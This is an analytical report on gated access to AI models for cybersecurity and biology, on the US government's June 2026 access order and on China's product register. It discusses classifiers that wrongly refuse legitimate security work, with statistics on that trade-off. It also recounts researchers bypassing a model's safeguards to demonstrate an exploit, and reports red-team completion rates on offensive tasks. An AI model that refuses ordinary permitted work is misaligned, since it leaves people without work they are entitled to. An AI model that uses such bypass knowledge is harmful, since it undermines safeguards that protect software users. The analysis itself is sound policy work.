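Reviewing only children's toys would be far cheaper. Murray and colleagues put the number of AI toy companies in China at over 1,500. If each submitted one toy, the same two-day test would need about 13 reviewers, or 53 if they repeated it every quarter. A single provider would see only some of those companies, and one that doesn't serve China should see even fewer. Such a review looks affordable for a large AI company. Requiring it before Kumma could be sold on GPT-4o would have been reasonable, although FoloToy could have built the bear on a less demanding provider's model from the start.

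Even a narrow review would put some burden on honest toymakers, and a delay of a few weeks in the autumn could lose a small firm its Christmas sales. A complete ban would do more harm, because it would shut out tutoring products and Curio's fairly cautious rocket as well as Kumma. One study that PIRG cites found that talking to a chatbot improved primary-school pupils' results in English as a foreign language. PIRG doubts that general-purpose chatbots belong in toys at all, partly because nobody yet knows how an artificial friend affects a small child's development. A content review can't resolve that objection, because a toy might answer every question about knives safely and still be a bad companion for a three-year-old.

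A review limited to toys also depends on developers admitting they make toys. In November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s. They had found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, and many listings advertised a toy for children as young as three but gave its age range as 16 to 18. Amazon says brands need its approval to sell AI toys, but Hale (2026), in *Amazon Requires Approval for AI Toys, but Kid-Labeled Ones Still Showed Up*, found child-labelled ones in its store in December. Sellers who give a shop a false age range would presumably enter the same one on a provider's form, so the provider would also need to check how they advertise the toy.

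## Access to cybersecurity and biology capabilities, 2026

A toymaker can start building on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models without getting the toy approved. But both companies' public models block much of the work involving computer hacking and the riskier parts of biology, and customers who need these capabilities have to apply. By December 2026, both companies ran tiered programmes for security professionals, and Anthropic ran another for life scientists.

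### The same request from a tester and a thief

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an intruder can use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Defenders also write exploits, because a scan of a large program may find hundreds of possible flaws, and a security team often can't tell which ones matter until someone attacks a test copy. Companies also hire penetration testers, who break into their clients' systems with permission and report how they did it. A tester and a thief can send a model identical requests, since they differ only in the client's permission, which isn't visible to the model.

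OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a request of this kind, in which a user asks for a Mac program that bypasses the prompts of Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the cookies in the Chrome browser. Cookies keep people logged in, so a thief could use them to take over accounts. A tester could use the same program to show a client how much an attacker could take from one infected laptop. OpenAI tried the request on four combinations of model and access level and got an answer from only one.

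In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided blocked activities into two groups. Writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk were prohibited uses because hardly anyone does either for defence, and they remained blocked even for approved users. Exploiting vulnerabilities was "high risk dual use", and vetted defenders could have that block removed.

### Why classifiers block harmless work

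A safety classifier in effect estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the provider chooses the cut-off above which to block it. A low cut-off catches more attackers but also blocks some harmless requests that resemble an attack.

Anthropic's public models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), though the company is trying to reduce mistaken blocks on ordinary secure coding. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, its research product head, Dianne Penn, said the company was being deliberately conservative, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports. Fable 5 passed some blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and Penn expected some of them to be legitimate security work.

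*I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes one such mistake. In April, Helton asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new configuration options for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change to a project. He got an error message about violating the usage policy. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a block on work involving a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. Although "nothing about the worm changed", Claude helped once Anthropic had approved the writer's organisation.

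*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) points out that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. A wide safety margin therefore mostly blocks defenders' requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives 10,000 security requests, 100 of them from attackers. A cautious filter blocks 95 of the attackers' requests and 4,000 of the defenders'. A looser filter blocks 70 of the attackers' requests and 500 of the defenders'. Loosening the filter for everyone would let through 3,500 more harmless requests and 25 more harmful ones.

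Vetting gives the provider another option. If professionals who could pass a check sent 3,000 of the 4,000 blocked requests, the provider could approve those people and keep the cautious setting for everyone else. This would allow nearly as many harmless requests as a looser setting and still stop almost all the attackers, as long as few attackers got approved. The other 1,000 requests would stay blocked, and might come from students or from programmers like Helton who didn't know their work needed a licence.

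### How much the approved tiers unblock

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested their tiers on difficult offensive tasks. OpenAI measured how often its models responded to requests about tasks such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Todd reports the results in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

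| Access level | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, public GPT-5.6 Sol | completed 1.5% of requests |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue with GPT-5.6 Sol | completed 2.0% |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red with GPT-5.5-Cyber | completed 57.3% |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red with GPT-5.6-Cyber | completed 95.0% |
| Anthropic, public model | blocked at the first prompt every time |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | blocked in 46 of 50 trials |
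| Anthropic, Red Team Access | blocked in none, completed 34 of 50 |

Daybreak Blue removes OpenAI's outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the completion rate barely changes because OpenAI also trained the model to refuse such requests. The company had to train a separate model to reach a 95% completion rate. Blue and Defense Access can still be useful despite their low figures, since both are for work like analysing malware, which these tests don't measure. A false-refusal rate for that everyday work would be more informative, but neither company gives one alongside these results. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

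Anthropic's Red Team result matches the model's result without safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some acts in real time, such as deploying ransomware, but for most of an approved tester's work it relies on having approved the right people and on noticing if they misbehave.

### From Project Glasswing to an application form

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too risky for general release, to about 50 organisations whose software many others depend on. They included Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In June it added roughly 150 more in 15 countries, with more from power, water and healthcare, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report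 that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got in. (A suspension in June, under US export controls, interrupted access to the next version, Mythos 5.)

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself, and organisations spent two months lobbying for a place. Everyone else could apply to the first Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the blocks on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. The program had one level of access, and by July Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days.

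On October 6 Anthropic merged the two schemes into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, all including Mythos. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood at the start of December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
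| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

### What applicants must prove

Applicants for Defense Access pass Anthropic's usual identity check, describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. Organisations also confirm that they have certain security controls.

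Red Team applicants must prove that they do red teaming for a living. A testing firm can qualify with one strong credential in its own name, such as a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house team must show that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

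Anthropic reviews every organisation for Specialized Access together with the US government, but existing Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models. A new applicant has to explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power station doesn't by itself qualify an applicant, since most operators need to defend their systems rather than attack them.

This is the risk-based approach that banks are supposed to follow, and Anthropic seems to apply it more closely than the banks in the email experiments did. It suits people with a public record, but two gifted testers who founded a firm six months ago and have no CVE credit would have to wait or settle for Defense Access.

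An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists five factors that can count against an applicant. They include the tier it requests and whether Anthropic can confirm its identity. Anthropic also considers whether the organisation's main business is defence, and whether someone could divert the access or a government could compel the organisation to share it. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, even if the firm itself is trustworthy, because it might pass the capability on.

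The security controls are meant to address stolen accounts. Red Team members must confirm that they use company-controlled devices, limit outgoing network connections and run background checks. They also need phishing-resistant login, typically a physical security key or similar device that won't work on a fake website. Defense Access members have until December 15, 2026 to adopt this kind of login and stop using API keys. In the meantime their keys expire within seven days, which limits how long a thief could use a stolen one. Anthropic relies on applicants' own statements for some of these controls, such as the background checks, but it can enforce the rule on keys through its own software.

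Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their traffic (for 30 days with Mythos) so it can look for misuse. A security firm may be reluctant to leave details of a client's unfixed flaws on another company's computers. Some customers are already exempt, and Anthropic is preparing a version that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage.

In July Anthropic wrote that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. A refused applicant can keep using the public models and reapply after seven days. Anyone who asks for a high tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while the review continues.

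### Selling something built on a restricted model

Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems. The organisation needs separate approval for each service or product in which it uses the model for customers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when someone can talk to the model directly and steer it. Someone who can only receive a patch has far less opportunity to misuse the model.

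Anthropic sorts offerings by how much direct access the customer has to the model. In a managed service, the seller's staff run the model and review everything before the customer sees it. In a constrained product, customers use software that runs the model in the background, but they can't direct the model or read its raw output. Anything else is an unconstrained product, such as a security assistant with a chat box.

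When the new programme opened in October, Anthropic reviewed applications only for managed services. By December it also accepted applications for constrained products, provided they were limited to Defense Access and had data retention switched on. It aims to decide on both kinds of application in about a week. Unconstrained products had no application route. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

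Managed services and constrained products go through something close to the product review that OpenAI dropped in 2022. The seller describes what the product does and who uses it, and a named company officer signs off. This review is practical for Anthropic because few products need a restricted model. If the seller later changes the product, Anthropic may be able to tell from the retained traffic.

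### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which it divided into two tiers in August 2026. The Blue tier, which individuals can apply for, reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work. On GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, Blue members face the same safeguards as everyone else. The Red tier is only for approved organisations and adds models that OpenAI trained for security research. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

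OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and risk, as well as their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion favours prominent applicants, since an unknown researcher would struggle to prove that ability. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

OpenAI first told individuals to start logging in with a physical security key by September 1, then gave existing users until October 1. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, a login credential saved on a phone doesn't count, and neither do two key models from one manufacturer. Someone whose account no longer has a qualifying key can lose approval, and fixing the problem doesn't automatically restore it. These rules make it much harder for a thief to use an approved account, but they can also lock out honest members.

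After an organisation is approved, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for a specific API project, which can't be the organisation's default one. Newer models also keep their standard safeguards unless the individual request turns Daybreak on. A company that serves the public can therefore keep its customers' traffic off Daybreak, and OpenAI requires it to. Members may not resell Daybreak access, embed it in a product or extend it to customers in any other way.

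The exception is the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. Approved partners can build the models into security products and services, but their customers don't get access to the models themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners. Most are very large companies, such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco, but they also include specialists like SpecterOps.

After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI also removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised for what it called "our error", but those users had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of success. The troubleshooting guide doesn't give the date or the number of accounts.

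### A small firm with a scanner

A hypothetical company with five employees offers a vulnerability scanner. A customer connects its code, and the scanner returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The company wants a stronger model to confirm which flaws are real, because the public models keep blocking that step.

At Anthropic, it would first apply for Defense Access as a business. If all went well, it would get approval in two days and could then use the model on its own code. Next, it would register the scanner as a constrained product and wait about another week. Until Anthropic approved the scanner, customer traffic would have to stay in a separate workspace with the ordinary safeguards. The engineers would also need to replace their API keys with short-lived credentials by mid-December.

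The answer depends on some small design choices. If the company added a chat box where customers could ask the model about a flaw, the scanner would become an unconstrained product, and the company couldn't apply. If the scanner proved each flaw by breaking into the customer's live system, that would be penetration testing, which Defense Access doesn't cover. The company could try to qualify for Red Team Access and sell the test as a managed service, but then its five staff would have to run every job and review every report, which they couldn't do for many customers.

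At OpenAI, the same company could apply for Daybreak Blue and use it internally, but it would have to join the partner programme to run its scanner on Blue. OpenAI invites security companies to apply, but its announcement gives no entry criteria or target time for a decision, and a five-person firm is far smaller than a partner like Accenture. The scanner will probably run on Anthropic's restricted models or OpenAI's public ones, at least for a while.

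Both providers also sell products that do much the same job as some applicants' products. Claude Security scans a business customer's code with Mythos and suggests patches, and OpenAI's Daybreak plugin scans code and prepares patches for review. Each provider therefore judges applications from its competitors, as Apple did when it reviewed Google's telephone app. Nothing in either company's rules suggests that it refuses rivals, and several partners sell competing products. But if a company that sells code scanners were rejected, it would have no independent body to appeal to.

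### Biology

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program works on the same principle. Approved researchers get Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions on sensitive work. Approval in one field doesn't carry over to another, so a vetted penetration tester is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards.

The two versions share a model, so any difference in their test scores comes from the safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. The safeguards evidently reduce performance on general scientific work very little. For designing new proteins that bind to a target, Anthropic publishes only the Mythos score, 85.1%, so we don't know how much the safeguards hinder protein designers who aren't vetted.

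Credentials are probably harder to provide in biology than in security. A self-taught bug hunter can point to public CVE credits, while a biologist mostly has an employer and perhaps a biosafety certificate, which, as Wybitul noted, some countries don't issue.

### Does a head start help defenders?

Both companies justify selective access by saying that defenders should get the strongest models first. Attackers will eventually get similar models through public releases, theft or rival developers, but they won't be able to use vulnerabilities that defenders have already fixed. A few months of exclusive access could therefore make software permanently safer, while releasing a model to everyone at once would start a race between attackers and defenders.

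Plenty of evidence shows that the models find flaws. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix.

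The argument also depends on people installing fixes before the head start ends, and the record on this is much weaker. Fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Todd reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of disclosures. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 were marked as fixed, which is 0.8% of all findings and 7% of those in the ledger. Some fixes may be missing from the ledger, and the partners' own flaws are counted separately, but the backlog is clearly large. Two days after launching the new programme, Anthropic (2026) admitted that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

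Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic or Glasswing. This could mean that the head start is working, or that most of the flaws were never attractive to attackers. I lean towards the second explanation because VulnCheck found that 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered vulnerabilities had been exploited, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities of all kinds.

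The length of the head start depends on models the two companies don't control. Oathout and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested models on 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a harmful answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%. An open-weight model may answer a request badly, but an attacker with modest needs can already get help without applying to a company for access.

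### Who gets to choose

Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" in cybersecurity. Security companies used to compete on staff, data and infrastructure, but they may now also need a model that they can get only if one of these two companies approves. Both AI companies profit from this arrangement. Glasswing's first members were mostly large and well connected, although a small water utility may be at greater risk from hackers than Microsoft is.

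Anthropic's main reply is that it has widened access as its safeguards improved. Defense Access is open to individual researchers, regional hospitals and town utilities, and the two-day target suggests Anthropic doesn't intend it to be exclusive. Defenders who can't get access may still benefit from products that run Mythos in the background. Anthropic is also giving $35 million in credits to open-source security work and offering free scans to open-source projects, whose volunteer maintainers are least able to lobby.

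These measures make the objection less serious for a hospital that mainly wants its security flaws found, but Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It also judges whether they were broken. The US government's role in the top tier adds a second opinion, but that may not reassure a power company in a country on poor terms with Washington. Anthropic says it is working to make more organisations eligible, including abroad.

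Releasing the models to everyone would end AI companies' power to choose who gets access, but defenders would also lose their head start over attackers. A better remedy would be to keep the vetting but have someone outside the company hear appeals, and to publish the number of applicants refused in each tier. Neither change would give attackers anything useful.

### Misuse by approved customers

Neither company's guide to its programme describes a case in which a vetted customer misused the access, or gives the number of members removed. This is little evidence that misuse is rare. The new tiers are only a few months old, and a provider may be unable to tell an approved tester who attacks the wrong company from one doing authorised work unless the target's owner reports that it never gave permission.

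The closest evidence predates the current form of these programmes. The resellers that supplied Chinese laboratories with Claude gained access partly through Anthropic's scheme for security researchers. They wanted ordinary access in bulk, but an account that also allows exploit writing would be worth more to them. Anthropic's seat limits and short-lived credentials should make such an account harder to share.

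An approved customer can also cause damage accidentally, because these models often work as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI warns that a model with reduced safeguards may behave in unintended ways. It advises customers to keep such agents away from sensitive live systems and the open internet, and to use a feature that checks risky actions before the agent takes them. In August it was "strongly encouraging" Daybreak customers to turn on that feature, but did not require it.

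## Government control of access: the US order of June 2026 and China's application register

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own rules about who could use their strongest hacking models, but in June 2026 the US government started making some of those decisions. It ordered Anthropic to keep two new models away from foreign nationals, and two weeks later OpenAI released its next model only to customers the government had approved.

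### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Fable was open to everyone, while Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received a US government letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered the company's own foreign employees, and the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

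The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its models back on sale, though it also reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

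The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Two months earlier, it had begun asking some Claude users for ID, but it hadn't asked API customers. The ID it accepts includes driving licences, which usually don't state nationality.

Business customers make the problem harder because their programmers and end users may be of several nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might need controls on foreign employees, contractors and affiliates. They might also need to stop their own automated systems from sending requests to a restricted model. A small firm with a customer-service bot built on Fable would presumably have had to find out its customers' nationalities too.

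The restrictions then loosened in stages, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a milder version of the same process.

| From | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Some Glasswing partners | Everyone | Not yet released |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| June 26 | Over 100 approved US institutions | No customers | Approved partners |
| July 1 | Approved US institutions | Everyone | Approved partners |
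| July 8 | Approved US institutions | Everyone | Cleared for broad release |

The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer.

### What users lost

Fable's users had the model for three days before losing access for about 18 days. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable to "hundreds of millions of people", but that seems to be the number who could use it. Far fewer could have come to depend on it in three days. Anthropic's other models kept working, so developers could go back to the older Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 users waited 12 days for their first access to the model.

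The best-documented complaint came from Legion, an American company that makes software for litigation lawyers and has some Canadian developers working from Canada. Legion sued the government on June 23, and The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its claim that it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously". Legion called the harm immediate and irreparable, which is the usual claim from a company seeking an urgent court order. No court decided how much Legion had lost. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the firm that represented it.

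Before Fable came back, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and those requests then go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless requests are flagged. For a developer who writes ordinary software all day, this could easily add up to more lost work than the 18-day suspension did.

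Anthropic's own losses are also unknown. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned in its prospectus that government actions could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation. This risk had already materialised, unlike many of the remote risks that companies list in a prospectus.

### What the order prevented

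There is little evidence that the order stopped any misuse. Someone who wanted the help described in Amazon's report could have got it from GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale throughout, or from a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also said that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to a harmful result.

The government may have known more than it told Anthropic. Even if it didn't, officials could reasonably have feared that a small hole in the safeguards pointed to a larger one, since the underlying model was the best available at finding and exploiting software flaws. A pause of two or three weeks is a small sacrifice if the alternative is a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals. The pause led to a better classifier against this one technique, though Anthropic could have trained it without taking the model offline. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation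 (CAISI), examined the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

Nationality was a poor way to sort users. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, Legion's Canadian programmers would have lost access, while an American extortionist could have kept it. The government said it was worried about misuse by military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but their officers would be unlikely to sign up under their own names. The Chinese laboratories that copied Claude had been buying access through resellers with false identities for months.

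### Choosing the customers

In the spring, before the June order, the White House rejected a plan to give about 70 more companies access to Anthropic's Mythos, which roughly 50 companies already had. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, officials were concerned about security and thought Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Anthropic still announced a larger expansion at the start of June.

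In a letter of June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them, including major companies and government agencies. Everyone else still needed a licence, according to GDN Online's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 cleared for limited critical infrastructure use*. Many of the approved companies were Glasswing members, but Glasswing had about 200 members, so a large share were still waiting. On June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest, including its foreign partners.

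The Commerce Department didn't explain how it chose the organizations on its list, according to GovCon Wire. One clue is Semafor's report that officials had objected to a Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, that they considered too close to China. The objection may have been sound, but a hospital or bank left off the list had no criteria to check itself against and no stated way to appeal.

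The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in late June that the model would go first to a small group of partners. Altman wrote in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* reports that only customers approved by the administration could use the main version. Altman did not object to safety testing. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote in a post quoted by DW. CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the limits ended on July 8, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on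 OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

It is unclear how voluntary OpenAI's agreement was. The request came within two weeks of the order to Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI had certainly taken note of that order. But no order to OpenAI is publicly known, and the company had begun working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's suspension.

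In mid-July CNBC, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the government would now have to approve the partner lists for both companies' cybersecurity programmes. The approvals would run through Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and called participation voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* presents both accounts and accepts CNBC's.

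The rules Anthropic published in October suggest the government has a narrower role than CNBC's sources expected. Anthropic mentions government involvement only for Specialized Access, its highest tier, and describes access to the lower tiers, which most applicants want, as its own decision. Either the government settled for a smaller role, or it has a say in the lower tiers that Anthropic hasn't disclosed.

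### A private rulebook

Nobody outside a small circle can check which of these is true, because the government has kept its standards private. An executive order of June 2 asked companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners got them. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. In August the White House went through its framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but wouldn't publish it. Critics fear that Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

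The risk that attackers would use a published list of the hacking abilities that worry the government may justify some secrecy, but it doesn't explain why a company can't learn what kind of organisation qualifies for access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, but its powers are set out in published law.

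RUSI also thinks each AI company is in a weak position if it has to negotiate alone. Being a trusted partner of the government can be commercially valuable, and a company that refuses a voluntary request may fear an order. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process written into law and based on technical facts. The FRONTIER Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. One co-sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that decisions under it could be "seen and questioned".

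Other critics want fewer restrictions of any kind. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that limiting access to America's best models threatened the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the partial approval of June 26 "a practical interim step" in a Reuters story carried by Hiru News, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*. But she warned that the longer American companies lacked a settled way to release new models widely, the more likely China would be to catch up.

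### Does any law require providers to know their customers?

American AI companies have much looser duties than banks. Like any American business, they may not deal with people on the government's sanctions lists, and OpenAI screens for them automatically at sign-up. Beyond sanctions, the government has mostly tried to regulate AI access through export controls, which bar sellers from supplying something to certain people and leave the sellers to identify them.

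The June order was an extreme example of government control of access. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that lets it notify a single company by letter that it needs a licence if a product might reach a hostile country's military intelligence service.

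The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, or sending requests to one as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website, it said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. A bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it power over remote access, which suggests that Congress didn't think it already had that power. Mayer Brown also finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to restrict every foreigner.

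Legion's lawsuit would have tested some of this, but it ended without a ruling, so the department could send a similar letter to any provider at any time. Such a letter doesn't mention customer checks, but a company that doesn't know who its customers are can comply only by switching the product off, as Anthropic did.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed the closest thing to a KYC requirement. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal hadn't become a final rule when President Biden left office a year later, and President Trump immediately revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. The rule probably wouldn't have covered model APIs anyway, because it applied to renting computers on which customers can run software of their choice, which an API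 doesn't offer.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 also concerns computers, specifically remote access to advanced chips and servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, wants the rule to stop companies from getting around limits on shipping chips by renting the same chips in a third country (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China or certain other countries.

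"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure the US government uses to compare chips. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that link their computers into one network must count their combined performance. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

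A data centre operator will therefore need to know who ultimately owns its largest customers. This requirement is a legal counterpart to the ownership rule that Anthropic adopted voluntarily in 2025. But neither BIS's announcement nor Morrison Foerster's description of the new control extends it to people who use a model through an API. A Chinese company that buys answers from an American model isn't renting 760 chips, although if the customer is very large, it might be unclear whose computing it is. The rule doesn't require a provider to identify the start-ups and hobbyists who make up most of its API customers.

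### China's register of applications

China requires developers to register individual products. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. A developer that only calls a model someone else has filed, through an API or otherwise, has the lighter duty of registering its application with the CAC's local office and showing users the model's name and filing number.

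According to the CAC, companies had filed 302 services by the end of 2024, and developers had registered 105 applications with its local offices. The number of registered applications seems low for a country of China's size. About three times as many products were live on OpenAI's GPT-3 alone in March 2021, and Murray and colleagues counted over 1,500 AI toy companies in China in 2025. Some developers may have filed their product as a full service, and others make products only for export or for use inside a company, which the rules don't cover. Even so, many products were probably running unregistered.

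The register shows officials the name of each developer, product and model, which is roughly what OpenAI collected on its GPT-3 launch form until 2022. The model entry could still be wrong. In 2026, Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude, so an application registered as using Moonshot's Kimi could have shown its users Claude's answers without its developer knowing.

The CAC lists the products that got through, but doesn't publish how many it turned away or how many developers gave up. Judging whether a refusal was false would also require knowing the reason for it. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a history app turned away for discussing the Tiananmen Square killings would be a false refusal by most standards outside China.

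China's approach has one advantage over the American order. Developers know the duty in advance and it applies to each product, so they can prepare for it, whereas Legion found out about the US restriction when its model stopped working.

### Models that nobody can switch off

Anthropic could suspend Fable within hours because every copy ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. Nobody, including Moonshot, could have suspended downloaded copies of Kimi K2.7.

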